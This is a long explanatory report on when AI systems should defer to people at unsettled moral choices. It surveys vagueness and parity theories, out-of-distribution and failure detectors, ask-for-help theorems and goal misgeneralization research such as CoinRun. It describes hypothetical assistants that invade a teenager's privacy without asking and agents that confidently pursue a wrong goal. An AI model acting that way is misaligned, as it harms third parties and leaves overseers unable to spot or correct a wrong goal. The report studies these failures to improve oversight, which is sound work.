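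A second family of views changes the logic, treating borderline claims as neither true nor false (a *gap*), both true and false (a *glut*), or true to some degree. Williams illustrates the difference with a bowerbird that values only the number of blue objects. It can peck right and get one blue object, or peck left and get two that are borderline blue. Suppose an object counts if it is true that it is blue. On the gap view, the borderline pair adds nothing, so the bird should peck right. On the glut view, both count in full, so it should peck left. On the degree view, two objects that are each blue to degree 0.6 total 1.2, so it should peck left, while two at 0.4 total 0.8, so it should peck right. In each of these cases the bird has a definite best choice, even though the objects' colour is still borderline.

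This trick does not transfer easily to the two charities, where we lack a rate of exchange. When it is indeterminate what you ought to do, gap and glut theorists can give usable advice only by allowing both options. But suppose you promised the bowerbird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Surely you should bring the spoon, and neither theory easily explains why. A degree theorist can say that you should take the option whose permissibility is closest to fully true. Williams ranks this view first in its family.

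The account Williams himself defends, *mind-making*, keeps classical logic. On this account, an option is permissible in the decision sense as long as it is not determinately wrong, so you may vote for either candidate. But you must make up your mind whether words like yours amount to a promise, and treat similar words the same way from then on. Making up your mind this way is more than picking at random between equal options. Anyone who criticises your vote has to take the opposite side on the indeterminate question, with no better grounds than yours. You may still feel uneasy, because the same process could easily have led you to the opposite verdict. For the same reason, a conscientious person brings the spoon. The fork is also permissible, but choosing it means relying needlessly on an arbitrary judgement.

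Williams does not choose an overall winner, and offers the best representative of each family as a candidate for further work. If mind-making is right, a person's answer about one vague promise sets a policy for later ones, and a system that stores it as a single vote loses most of what the person decided. But mind-making alone does not explain why a human should decide. If both options are permissible, a neutral critic could not fault a system for picking either one. The reason to consult a person has to be that the decision is theirs to make.

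### Who can settle a duty

*Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention* (Dougherty, 2016) describes a neighbourhood with no customs about noisy parties. Noise at 8pm is fine and noise at 3am is wrong, but a party still loud at 11.30pm is a borderline case. If the residents' association unanimously agrees that parties may stay noisy until midnight and no later, the 11.30 party becomes permissible. The residents have used their *normative powers*, the abilities to change what people owe each other by communicating a choice. Each has given up a claim to quiet before midnight and accepted a duty to be quiet after it.

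The residents can do the same without a meeting. Suppose Jones happens to end her party at midnight, Smith and then Bloggs copy her, and a pattern forms. If the neighbours merely put up with it and half resent it, the moral position does not change. But if they come to accept midnight as the proper time, and everyone knows this, they have waived their claims as effectively as by a vote. Someone who recorded only when the music stopped could not tell which of these had happened.

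Dougherty sets strict limits on what such an agreement can do. It works only within the community that makes it. An unjust convention may have no force, and members of an oppressed group who have absorbed a norm of deference have typically not waived any claims by doing so. A majority cannot waive a minority's claims, but the minority may still be bound if its members accept majority rule on such matters or kept quiet when they could easily have objected.

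People can also waive only what others owe them. Dougherty considers the abortion of a foetus that is a borderline case of a person. The doubt about whether this is permissible does not come from the claims of the people who might make an agreement, so they cannot make it determinately permissible by agreement. They can take on stricter duties or promise not to punish anyone involved. That promise gives people more legal and social freedom but does not change whether the abortion is morally permissible. In a case like this, a human decision may authorise a system to act without making the act acceptable.

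If a visitor from another town says "midnight is fine", that doesn't settle the question about the party, because the visitor has no claim to waive. But the same visitor might be the best person to ask how much fish matter.

### Parity and the vagueness theorists

So far this report has treated the choice between the two charities as indeterminate. The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects this view and holds that two options can be *on a par*, a fourth way to compare alongside better, worse and equally good. One of her examples is a choice between careers in investment banking and interior design.

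The usual argument that such options are not equal is the *small-improvement argument*, which the extra £10 for the youth club illustrated. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the principle behind it, which is that anything preferred to one of two equal options must also be preferred to the other. In the career example, a slightly larger bonus in banking would improve that option but does not seem to make it better than design.

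The argument also counts against treating hard comparisons as ordinary uncertainty. If you were unsure which career was better and their expected values were equal, an extra penny ought to decide it. But the argument does not establish parity, because it may be vague whether the improved banking job is better than design. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang accepts that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness and gives two further reasons for rejecting that explanation.

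The first concerns arbitrary decisions. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can simply decide to count him as bald, and that settles the question. But if you arbitrarily declare that banking is the better career, how the careers compare is still just as open. Chang calls this *resolutional remainder*. She denies that it comes from high stakes. A teacher who arbitrarily declares Timmy's finger painting more beautiful than Tommy's has not settled which is more beautiful, though little is at stake.

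Chang's other reason is about changing one's mind. Suppose you choose design over banking, and then someone offers you the banking job again without its year-end bonus. If you take it, you end up with a worse version of the job you first turned down. If "better" is merely vague, at least one of your choices was a mistake, because no precise meaning of the word could rank design above banking, banking above banking without the bonus, and banking without the bonus above design. Chang thinks people may rationally change direction like this and accept the loss, which she calls *normative leakage*.

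On her view, a person facing options on a par can *commit* to one by putting themselves behind some feature of it, such as the money, which gives them a new reason to choose it. They can also *drift*, choosing an option for the reasons they already had, without committing to it.

Chang herself says that most philosophers who write on the subject prefer vagueness. Constantinescu and Williams reply that the remainder is due to the high stakes, and Williams also attributes it to our knowledge that equally sensible people would decide otherwise. Wasserman objects that calling a question still open presupposes that one of the usual three answers is correct and we don't know which. Chang denies presupposing this. On leakage, Broome holds that the person does go wrong, but that most of the error can lie in the original decision to give up banking, which would explain why they might regret that decision.

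The argument from resolutional remainder looks weaker than Chang suggests. "Permissible" is a standard example of a vague moral word, yet nobody thinks we could settle whether Darryl may look away from his daughter for 30 seconds by arbitrarily choosing a more precise definition. The remainder may therefore be a feature of moral questions in general. Chang replies that if an arbitrary decision cannot settle a question, calling the question vague does not explain why it is hard. This challenge is fair, but it applies to any theory of moral vagueness and does not by itself favour parity.

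The argument from leakage depends on whether you share her intuition about changing careers, and it affects what an assistant should do. Suppose an assistant knows you chose design over banking and then receives the offer without the bonus. If the choice was vague, the assistant could save you from a mistake by holding you to your earlier ranking. If the careers were on a par and you merely drifted into design, it should ask you again.

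### Bringing people in at hard choices

Chang has based a proposal for AI on parity. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes a talk Chang gave in Oxford in February 2025. Chang argued that most systems can only conclude that A is better, that B is better or that they are equal. She wants them to recognise hard choices as well, and to bring in a human when they face one. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview with Cherwell, she said that ethics, law and economics also assume these are the only three possibilities.

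*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes how this might work in hiring. A system compares candidates and flags a hard choice between two with different strengths. The hiring committee then decides which values matter most in this case, and its answer changes how the algorithm ranks later candidates. The project was funded for one year and used simplified models, so there is little evidence yet that the design works.

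Chang's objection to predicting the committee's answer to save time is that a system can predict a commitment but cannot make it on people's behalf. If the system acts on the prediction alone, Chang argues, its values and theirs will diverge. Waiving a claim seems similar, since an accurate forecast that the neighbours would agree to midnight does not release anyone from a duty to keep quiet. A forecast is much more useful under moral ignorance, because if you already know what a reliable adviser will say, and why, you have most of the evidence that asking would give you.

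*Human in the Loop!* draws the boundary of human involvement in a strange place, though. Chang says that a machine facing uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy may always flip a coin, as far as the relation between the options goes, but may never do so in a hard choice. Under uncertainty, the rule fails to account for the canteen, where one option had the higher expected score. Under indeterminacy, it fails to account for the blue spoon. The 11.30 party is clearly a vague case, but the residents have a good claim to be asked before someone flips a coin to decide a matter that affects their sleep. Chang's qualification leaves room for such reasons, but a designer who applied the rule literally would leave the residents out.

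A system also has to recognise which choices are hard, and Wang argues that agents built to optimise cannot do this. Many combine their objectives into one weighted score, so one option can only be better than, worse than or equal to another. Others list the *Pareto-optimal* options, those that nothing else beats on one objective without losing on another. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both appear on that list, since each offers something the other lacks, but the choice between them is easy. Equally good options can appear on it too. The small-improvement test would distinguish equal options from hard choices, but it cannot do so using the system's own score, because any improvement to that score breaks a tie.

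Wang also criticises Chang for not saying which kinds of AI she means or what goes wrong if they cannot identify hard choices. Wang thinks keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many settings. A self-driving car selects a path at every time step by minimising a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other objectives, and it cannot stop to consult anyone about each path. People have to decide beforehand how to distribute the risk, and at present engineers mostly do this when they tune the weights.

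Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) address such decisions in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They give three explanations for why words like "safe" are vague in debates about AI: there is a boundary that we don't know, our language has not fixed one, or the things at stake cannot be fully compared. For the car, measurements can establish how far it travels before it stops. How wide a gap counts as safe for a cyclist is partly for the public to define. The trade-off between a passenger's risk and a pedestrian's may have no common measure. They conclude that mathematics alone cannot resolve this vagueness, and that developers need channels through which affected people can respond at several stages of design. They describe deliberation as a goal of AI safety as well as a means to it. Their approach suits the car better than an alert at the moment of choice would, because the car's weights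 already contain an answer by the time it is on the road, and it may drive without any sign of hesitation.

### What a detector has to report

A warning needs to indicate both that a choice is open and in what way it is open. If the warning is labeled only "uncertain", the system can't use it to determine whom to ask or what to do with the reply.

| Why the choice is open | Whom to ask | What the answer can do |
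|---|---|---|
| Moral ignorance | Anyone with good evidence or arguments | Change the probabilities |
| It is indeterminate what people owe each other | The people who hold the claims | Waive those claims or create new duties |
| Indeterminacy that does not come from the claims of those asked | Whoever has authority over the decision | Authorise an act, or impose a stricter duty, without making the act acceptable |
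| Options on a par | The person or body whose choice it is | Commit to an option, or choose it for now |

A system that treats the residents' agreement as evidence rather than a decision may average it with opinions from other towns and choose a closing time that nobody agreed to. If it treats the adviser's remark about fish as a decision, it will stop considering arguments on a question the adviser had no power to settle alone.

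The system will often be unsure which row it is in. Dougherty points out that the border between determinate and indeterminate cases is vague, and that people often cannot tell which kind of case they face. A detector could therefore report how likely each explanation is instead of choosing one. Asking people for their reasons along with their answer also helps. If the residents chose midnight because they believed the walls were soundproof, and a test shows that they aren't, the system has good reason to ask them again.

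## What out-of-distribution detectors measure

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector*, the type of detector that researchers have developed furthest, scores how much each input differs from the training data and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The flag doesn't show why a choice is open. A developer could easily make every flag trigger a question to a human, but whether those would be the right questions depends on what the score measures.

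Most of the evidence comes from *classifiers*, models that sort inputs (usually images) into a fixed list of classes. People rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat, so these experiments show how well the scores work when there is a right answer.

### Three families of score

A neural network that classifies images first turns the image into a list of numbers, its *features*. It then turns the features into one raw score per class, known as a *logit*. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to one:

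p(class k | x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The simplest detector takes the highest of these probabilities, the *maximum softmax probability*, and flags the input if it is low. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier produces logits of 4 and 1 for one photograph, which give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and logits of 1.2 and 1.0 for another, which give 0.55 and 0.45. A threshold of 0.7 flags only the second photograph. The flag means that no class is far enough ahead of the others. The probabilities cover only the classes on the list, so even for a photograph of an aeroplane, the probabilities of cat and dog add up to one.

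Another family measures distance in feature space. For the *Mahalanobis distance*, the developer records the average features μ_c of each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. If e(x) stands for the features of a new input x, its score is

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

This score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, scaled by the features' normal spread. Suppose one feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and an unrelated feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An input at (14, 5) is two standard deviations from the average, so it scores 4. An input at (10, 7) is closer in ordinary distance but four standard deviations away, so it scores 16. A threshold on the score sets a boundary around each class average, and the detector flags inputs whose features fall outside all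 of these boundaries.

Density methods don't need classes. A generative model learns to estimate p(x), the density of the training data around x, and the detector flags inputs for which p(x) is low, meaning that the training data are sparse in that region.

None of these scores has a natural threshold, so developers usually choose one using familiar inputs that they kept out of training. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) explains that ranking a new score against held-out familiar data turns any OOD score into a statistical test with a bounded rate of false alarms. If a detector flags only inputs that rank among the most unusual 5 per cent against that data, it will flag about one familiar input in twenty. This does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses.

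### Atypical features and unconfident predictions

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on classifiers test whether an input's features are atypical or whether the prediction is unconfident, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. Training a classifier does not specifically encourage either of these to correspond to novelty.

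In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 per cent accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to learn features that separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

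Larger networks learn more features, but the detector then has to use the right ones. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept only the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from a particular OOD collection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one OOD collection made the detector worse at finding others. A developer would need to know in advance what kind of novelty to expect, even though the detector is meant to catch inputs that nobody expected.

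Class probabilities are an unreliable way to detect new inputs. Some familiar inputs get unconfident predictions because more than one label fits them. For example, many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and class probabilities separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Other inputs are new but get confident predictions. A network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

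This second error is common. The researchers tested 14 image models against three OOD collections, each time setting the threshold so that the detector accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. The detector that used maximum softmax probability also accepted 66.5 per cent of the OOD images on average. The figure ranged from 45 per cent, for the largest model on one collection, to 83 per cent, for a small model on another.

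They found the same problem in text, using a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, the detectors accepted at least 95 per cent of sentence pairs taken from image captions, so they did no better than flagging one pair in twenty at random. However, these pairs involved the same task in a different style, and the model may have judged many of them correctly, in which case accepting them did no harm.

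The usual remedies help only in part. The researchers tried adding an "anything else" class to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. Another remedy, *outlier exposure*, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of unrelated images. This improved detection on most of the OOD collections, but it cut accuracy by over 10 per cent on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images of familiar classes. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even with the largest model tested, a classifier trained on both ImageNet and OOD images could not fully separate them by their features.

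Density models assess the inputs themselves, but they estimate only part of what determines whether an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar), and a density model gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although an input at 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, assigns lower density to inputs further right, and its AUROC is about 0.92.

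Density also depends on how fine the model's categories are. If the training data has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but spreads them over 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 breeds of cat, a model that tracks breeds will assign each dog about 100 times less probability than each cat, and will flag ordinary dogs first. The developer can fix this by having the model track species instead, but the density estimate doesn't show which categories to use.

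The critique does not rule out detectors that work well under suitable conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar examples alone if a fixed minimum distance separates the two kinds, though a mere lack of overlap is not enough in general. Some bad results come from bad tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that had included one of the training classes in its "OOD" set, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. On other data, however, the same paper finds a gap between real detectors and a classifier that has seen the OOD inputs, similar to the one Li and colleagues report.

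Realistic error rates make novelty a much weaker trigger than it was in the example of 1,000 choices, where a perfect novelty detector caught 10 of the 55 unsettled ones. Suppose the detector instead flags 5 per cent of the 900 familiar choices and 33.5 per cent of the 100 novel ones, as the image detters did on average, regardless of whether a choice is unsettled. A system that asks a question at each flag would ask about 78 questions and catch between five and six unsettled choices. Asking the same number of questions at random would catch about four. The rates for choices could differ from those for photographs, so a developer would have to measure them before relying on the flag.

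### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Developers usually want to detect unusual inputs so that they know when the model is about to make a mistake. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, pointed out that most OOD researchers claimed this purpose but scored detectors against an *outlier label*, which records whether the input came from outside the training distribution. The purpose called for a *failure label*, which records whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

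The two labels can conflict. Suppose a classifier trained to tell apes from bears is shown a kind of ape that was not in its training data. If it answers "ape", it is right, but a test based on the outlier label may still reward a detector for flagging the picture. If the classifier mistakes a familiar kind of ape for a bear, the same test rewards the detector for not flagging the picture.

Jaeger and colleagues compared how well methods from several research fields catch wrong answers. They tested the methods on ordinary test data, corrupted images, new subtypes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the maximum softmax probability across this range. The specialised OOD methods did best mainly when the new images were unrelated to the original task, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier.

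In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) still found this gap in models that recognise human actions from video. They compared maximum softmax probability with two popular OOD scores, the highest logit and the energy score, which combines all the logits. On the largest of their four datasets, maximum softmax probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.81 for the highest logit and 0.80 for energy. It also led on two of the other datasets, and all three scores were nearly equal on the fourth. Liu, Dong and colleagues add that outlier exposure, which helps with OOD detection, does not help with failure detection. It narrows the range of the model's confidence on familiar inputs, which makes correct and incorrect answers harder to tell apart.

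Improving a model on one task can make it worse at the other. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two copies of a network on the same photographs, one normally and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another. The CutMix copy was better at recognising handwritten digits as foreign to its training data, but its confidence was a worse guide to its own mistakes. The researchers recommend using two scores, each with its own threshold, so that the system accepts an answer only if the input looks familiar and the prediction looks reliable. Adding an OOD score helped considerably with inputs very unlike the training data, but hardly at all with new classes that resembled the old ones.

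More accurate models are not reliably better at detecting novelty either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in how they were trained. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76 per cent, the level of the standard version, and then declined slightly as accuracy rose further.

### Disagreement is not in the input

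All these experiments use questions with a known correct answer, and a failure label records whether the model's answer matches it. When people's values don't determine a correct answer, there is no failure to detect. A dataset may still contain an answer, perhaps the one most annotators gave. A failure detector trained on that dataset would warn when the model was likely to disagree with the majority. A model could match the majority every time, and so trigger no warning, while still deciding questions it should have left to others.

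An OOD score computed from requests alone cannot show whether people disagree about those requests either. If the residents of two towns send an AI assistant exactly the same requests, a density model trained on those requests will be the same in both towns. One request might come from a parent who wants a summary of their fifteen-year-old's private messages. Everyone in the first town might think this is acceptable, while in the second 51 per cent think so and 49 per cent think it is a serious wrong. The model would still give the request the same score in both towns.

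Feature distances and class probabilities come from models that also learn from people's answers, so they could in principle differ between the towns. But if the developers store only the majority's answer to each request, the training data are again identical. If they store every individual vote, a well-fitted model will give "acceptable" a probability near 1 in the united town and near 0.51 in the divided one. Maximum class probability can then give some information about disagreement. Similarly, the model has low confidence on ImageNet photographs with several objects because more than one label is reasonable. This low confidence is an error in novelty detection, but it would help to find contested choices. As with ambiguity rejection, though, a low probability can also have causes other than disagreement.

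Two cases show what happens when a system uses distance to decide whether to ask for help. A household robot has learned to put away white, brown and blue mugs, and its owner buys a fluorescent orange one. The colour moves the mug's features far from the stored average for mugs, so the detector flags it and the robot asks whether it may put the mug in the cupboard. The question isn't useful, because nobody has a view about orange mugs that would change the answer. In the second case, the assistant has handled thousands of requests to summarise messages, and the parent's request has features close to theirs. The model gives "comply" a high probability because that was the recorded answer to most of those requests, so the assistant writes the summary without asking.

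| Case | Unusual input? | Wrong prediction? | Unsettled value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot recognises an orange mug | Yes | No | No |
| The robot takes a white mug for a bowl | No | Yes | No |
| The assistant summarises a teenager's messages | No | No agreed answer to check against | Yes |

Better engineering can fix the mug case. Designers generally want a network to give the same answer when only colour, lighting or position changes, and a network whose features ignore colour would avoid the needless question. The same improvement wouldn't help with the parent's request, and might make matters worse if the network learns to ignore whose messages they are because whose they were made no difference to how to summarise them.

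### Asking when the nearest precedent is far away

There is still a good case for using distance to decide when an agent should ask a mentor for help, even if the detector can't recognise disagreement. If the mentor has already answered a very similar question, copying that answer should rarely do much harm, so the agent can save its questions for inputs that are far from any precedent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) formalises this idea as a theorem.

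In this model, an agent receives an input x at each of T time steps and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who then shows what to do. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe (irreparable harm) at step t. Multiplying the payoffs for all the steps gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

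The central assumption is *local generalization*. If π(x) is the mentor's action on input x, there must be a number L such that, for all inputs x and x′ and every step t,

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side is how much the chance of avoiding catastrophe in situation x changes when the mentor's action for x′ is used instead of the one for x. The right side is L times the distance between the two inputs. If L is 2 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, copying the precedent changes that chance by at most 0.02.

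This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent's expected regret approaches 1 in the worst case as T grows. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided, because the right action may change in so many separate places that the agent never asks about most of them.

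The positive result adds the condition that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that are not too concentrated in one place. (Both dimensions measure how complicated a pattern of answers the class can produce.) The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and draws one at each step. It then looks for the nearest stored input on which the mentor took the action that this policy proposes. If that input is too far away, the agent asks. It also asks at random now and then, to keep the weights accurate. With two possible actions and n features, the bounds are

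expected regret: O((dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T)

expected questions: O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + D^n))

Here d is the dimension of the policy class, σ measures how spread out the inputs are, and D is the greatest distance between any two inputs. If D stays bounded, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero. A similar result covers agents with more than two actions, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the approach to agents whose actions change the situations they face later.

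This is an achievement because the agent becomes self-sufficient without trying a disastrous action to learn that it is disastrous. It would ask about a few strangely coloured mugs and then stop. But progress can be slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds after a million steps with one feature are about 0.01 for the regret and 100,000 for the number of questions, rising to about 0.5 and 720,000 with ten features. These are upper limits, so an actual agent may do better, but language models represent their inputs with far more than ten features.

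Local generalization breaks down when a small change in a case reverses its moral verdict. Take two hospital records that describe the same plan to transplant a kidney from the same healthy adult to the same recipient, except that the donor has agreed in the first and refused in the second. The texts differ by one word, so suppose their distance is 0.01. The mentor would operate only in the first case. If taking a kidney from someone who refused counts as a catastrophe, then copying the first decision in the second case lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. The inequality becomes 1 ≤ L × 0.01, so L must be at least 100, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to L. If such pairs can be arbitrarily close together, no finite L satisfies the inequality for all of them, and the theorem no longer applies. Plaut and colleagues accept that some assumption of this kind is necessary. They show that if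 every departure from the mentor's action were a catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible in general.

They also partly answer the kidney case. The inputs can be any set of features for which local generalization holds, not only raw text, and a set that places consent and refusal far apart would restore a reasonable L. The algorithm needs only the distances, which they suggest an OOD detector could supply. But those distances would have to reflect the differences that matter morally, which requires someone to know beforehand that consent matters. If a model did not need the word "refused" in training, it may be like the network that never learned to separate cats from dogs, and a detector built on it may place the two records side by side.

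The assumption works better for the vague cases discussed earlier. If Darryl may look away from his daughter for 30 seconds, giving the same answer for 31 seconds adds very little risk, wherever the boundary of "permissible" lies. Distance is a reasonable guide when harm rises gradually along a scale, but it is a poor guide when the verdict depends on a condition that either holds or doesn't, such as consent.

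Even perfect distances would leave another problem. The theorem assumes that the mentor has exactly one action for each input, and it defines regret relative to that mentor alone. Suppose the assistant does ask about the teenager's messages, and the mentor tells it to write the summary. It will ask less and less about similar requests and follow the same policy for other families, some of whom would have refused. Its regret can still be zero, because it is doing what its mentor would do. An agent is right to stop asking about each party once the residents' association settles on midnight, because the association can decide for all the residents. But one parent can't decide for the family next door, and the distance between the two requests doesn't show whose answer is needed.

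## Why a system with the wrong goal does not signal doubt

The assistant that summarised a teenager's messages for a parent gave "comply" a high probability. Suppose that every message it summarised in training belonged to the user who asked. The goals "summarise whatever the user sends" and "summarise it unless that invades somebody's privacy" would then have led to the same output every time. An assistant that learned the first goal would give "comply" a high probability for the parent's request, because the request isn't difficult by that standard.

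*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The system's confidence concerns how to pursue the goal it learned, so it can be high even when that goal is wrong.

### Goals that training cannot separate

Imagine two developers who each train an agent on a platform game in which a coin always sits against the right-hand wall. Anna wants an agent that collects coins, so she gives a reward when it reaches the coin. Ben wants an agent that gets to the end of the level, so he gives the same reward when it reaches the wall. In training, the agent always reaches both at once. If x₁, …, x_N are the training runs and R is the reward, both developers are minimising

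loss = −(R(x₁) + … + R(x_N)) / N,

and R(xᵢ) is the same for Anna as for Ben on every run. If they use the same code and the same random numbers, they end up with identical networks.

If the coin is now moved to the middle of the level, the two agents still give the same probability to every action. If both head for the wall with a probability of 97 per cent at each step, Ben has what he wanted and Anna doesn't. Nothing computed from the network alone can show which developer got the right goal. A better signal might still show that Anna's and Ben's goals call for different actions here, which would be a good reason to ask, but an action probability doesn't measure that difference.

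Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define this situation a little more broadly and call it *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let U be the training goal, Ũ another goal, and S the set of conditions available for training. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, for every condition σ in S, the same policies are optimal for both:

argmax_π E_σ[U | π] = argmax_π E_σ[Ũ | π].

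Here E_σ[U | π] is the expected score on U when the agent follows policy π in condition σ. The two goals need not give equal rewards. If Ben's reward were twice as large as Anna's, the same policies would still be best. An agent that pursues Ũ perfectly in training also earns the most it can under U, so training has nothing to correct.

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as misgeneralizing its goal if it performs optimally on U in the training conditions but, in new conditions, performs optimally on some other goal and very badly on U. An agent that falls into a pit doesn't qualify, because it isn't pursuing any goal well. They then prove that a training method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if the method may produce any agent that is optimal in training and the environment is ambiguous between U and a goal that diverges sharply from U elsewhere.

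The proof shows only that this can happen. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) had already pointed out that how often it happens depends on the network and the training algorithm. Two settings of a network's parameters can both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. A developer gets one or the other depending on chance and on which patterns the network learns most easily.

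A wrong goal can survive training without matching the intended goal perfectly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training that includes a few levels where pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, such levels make up 1 per cent of training, and the developers accept any agent whose average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. By the paper's theorem, they can end up accepting an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. If such levels make up 90 per cent of those the agent meets after deployment, and the wrong goal can lower its score by more than 0.8 on each of them, its average may be more than 0.72 below the best possible.

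Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose repeatedly selecting the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy. In theory this prevents goal misgeneralization, and in their experiments it reduced the problem but did not always remove it. The method assumes, as they state openly, that developers have a reliable reward on the levels where the goals diverge. Developers can provide one when the intended goal is a coin, but when the right choice is unsettled, nobody can say which behaviour to reward.

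### The coin that moved

Anna's problem is a simplified version of a real experiment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated the problem in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and actions that led to reward become more likely. In the game CoinRun, the agents start on the left, avoid enemies and obstacles, and get a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of the course, the agents still ran the course skilfully but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this example to explain the problem.

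Each agent had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

Another test used levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall. A fall in the critic's estimate might have served as a warning, but by then the agent would have been well past the coin.

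Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents far better at going for it. But a developer who has never thought of moving the coin would not know to do this, which Shah and colleagues name as the main difficulty with making training more varied.

### Asking a mentor for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* used CoinRun to test whether an agent with this fault can at least ask for help at the right time. The expert was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, that supplied the first agent's next action on request. Each experiment used 1,000 random seeds, which are numbers the game uses to generate its levels.

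Five of the triggers used the agent's action probabilities, or the logits behind them. The agent asked if

- its highest probability was low,
- its highest logit was low,
- the probability of the action it had picked was low,
- the logit of the action it had picked was low, or
- the *entropy* of its probabilities was high.

Entropy is −Σ p log p, and it is greatest when all the actions are equally likely. With two actions and natural logarithms, it is about 0.69 when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and about 0.17 when they are 96% and 4%.

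Any trigger can look good if it fires often enough, because the expert then plays most of the level. The researchers therefore varied each trigger's threshold and compared the triggers at the same rate of asking. All five did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But most requests came too late, when the agent was already at the right-hand wall.

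The researchers then tried an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to fit familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. One version used the raw game image and barely beat the action-based triggers, perhaps because the coin fills so few pixels compared with the scenery and monsters. Another used the *latent* observation, the agent's own features taken from the second-to-last layer of its network. This version did clearly better, but the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level.

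Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, significantly outperformed the action-based triggers and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. The researchers suspect that random asking works because it brings the expert in early, before the agent has made its mistake.

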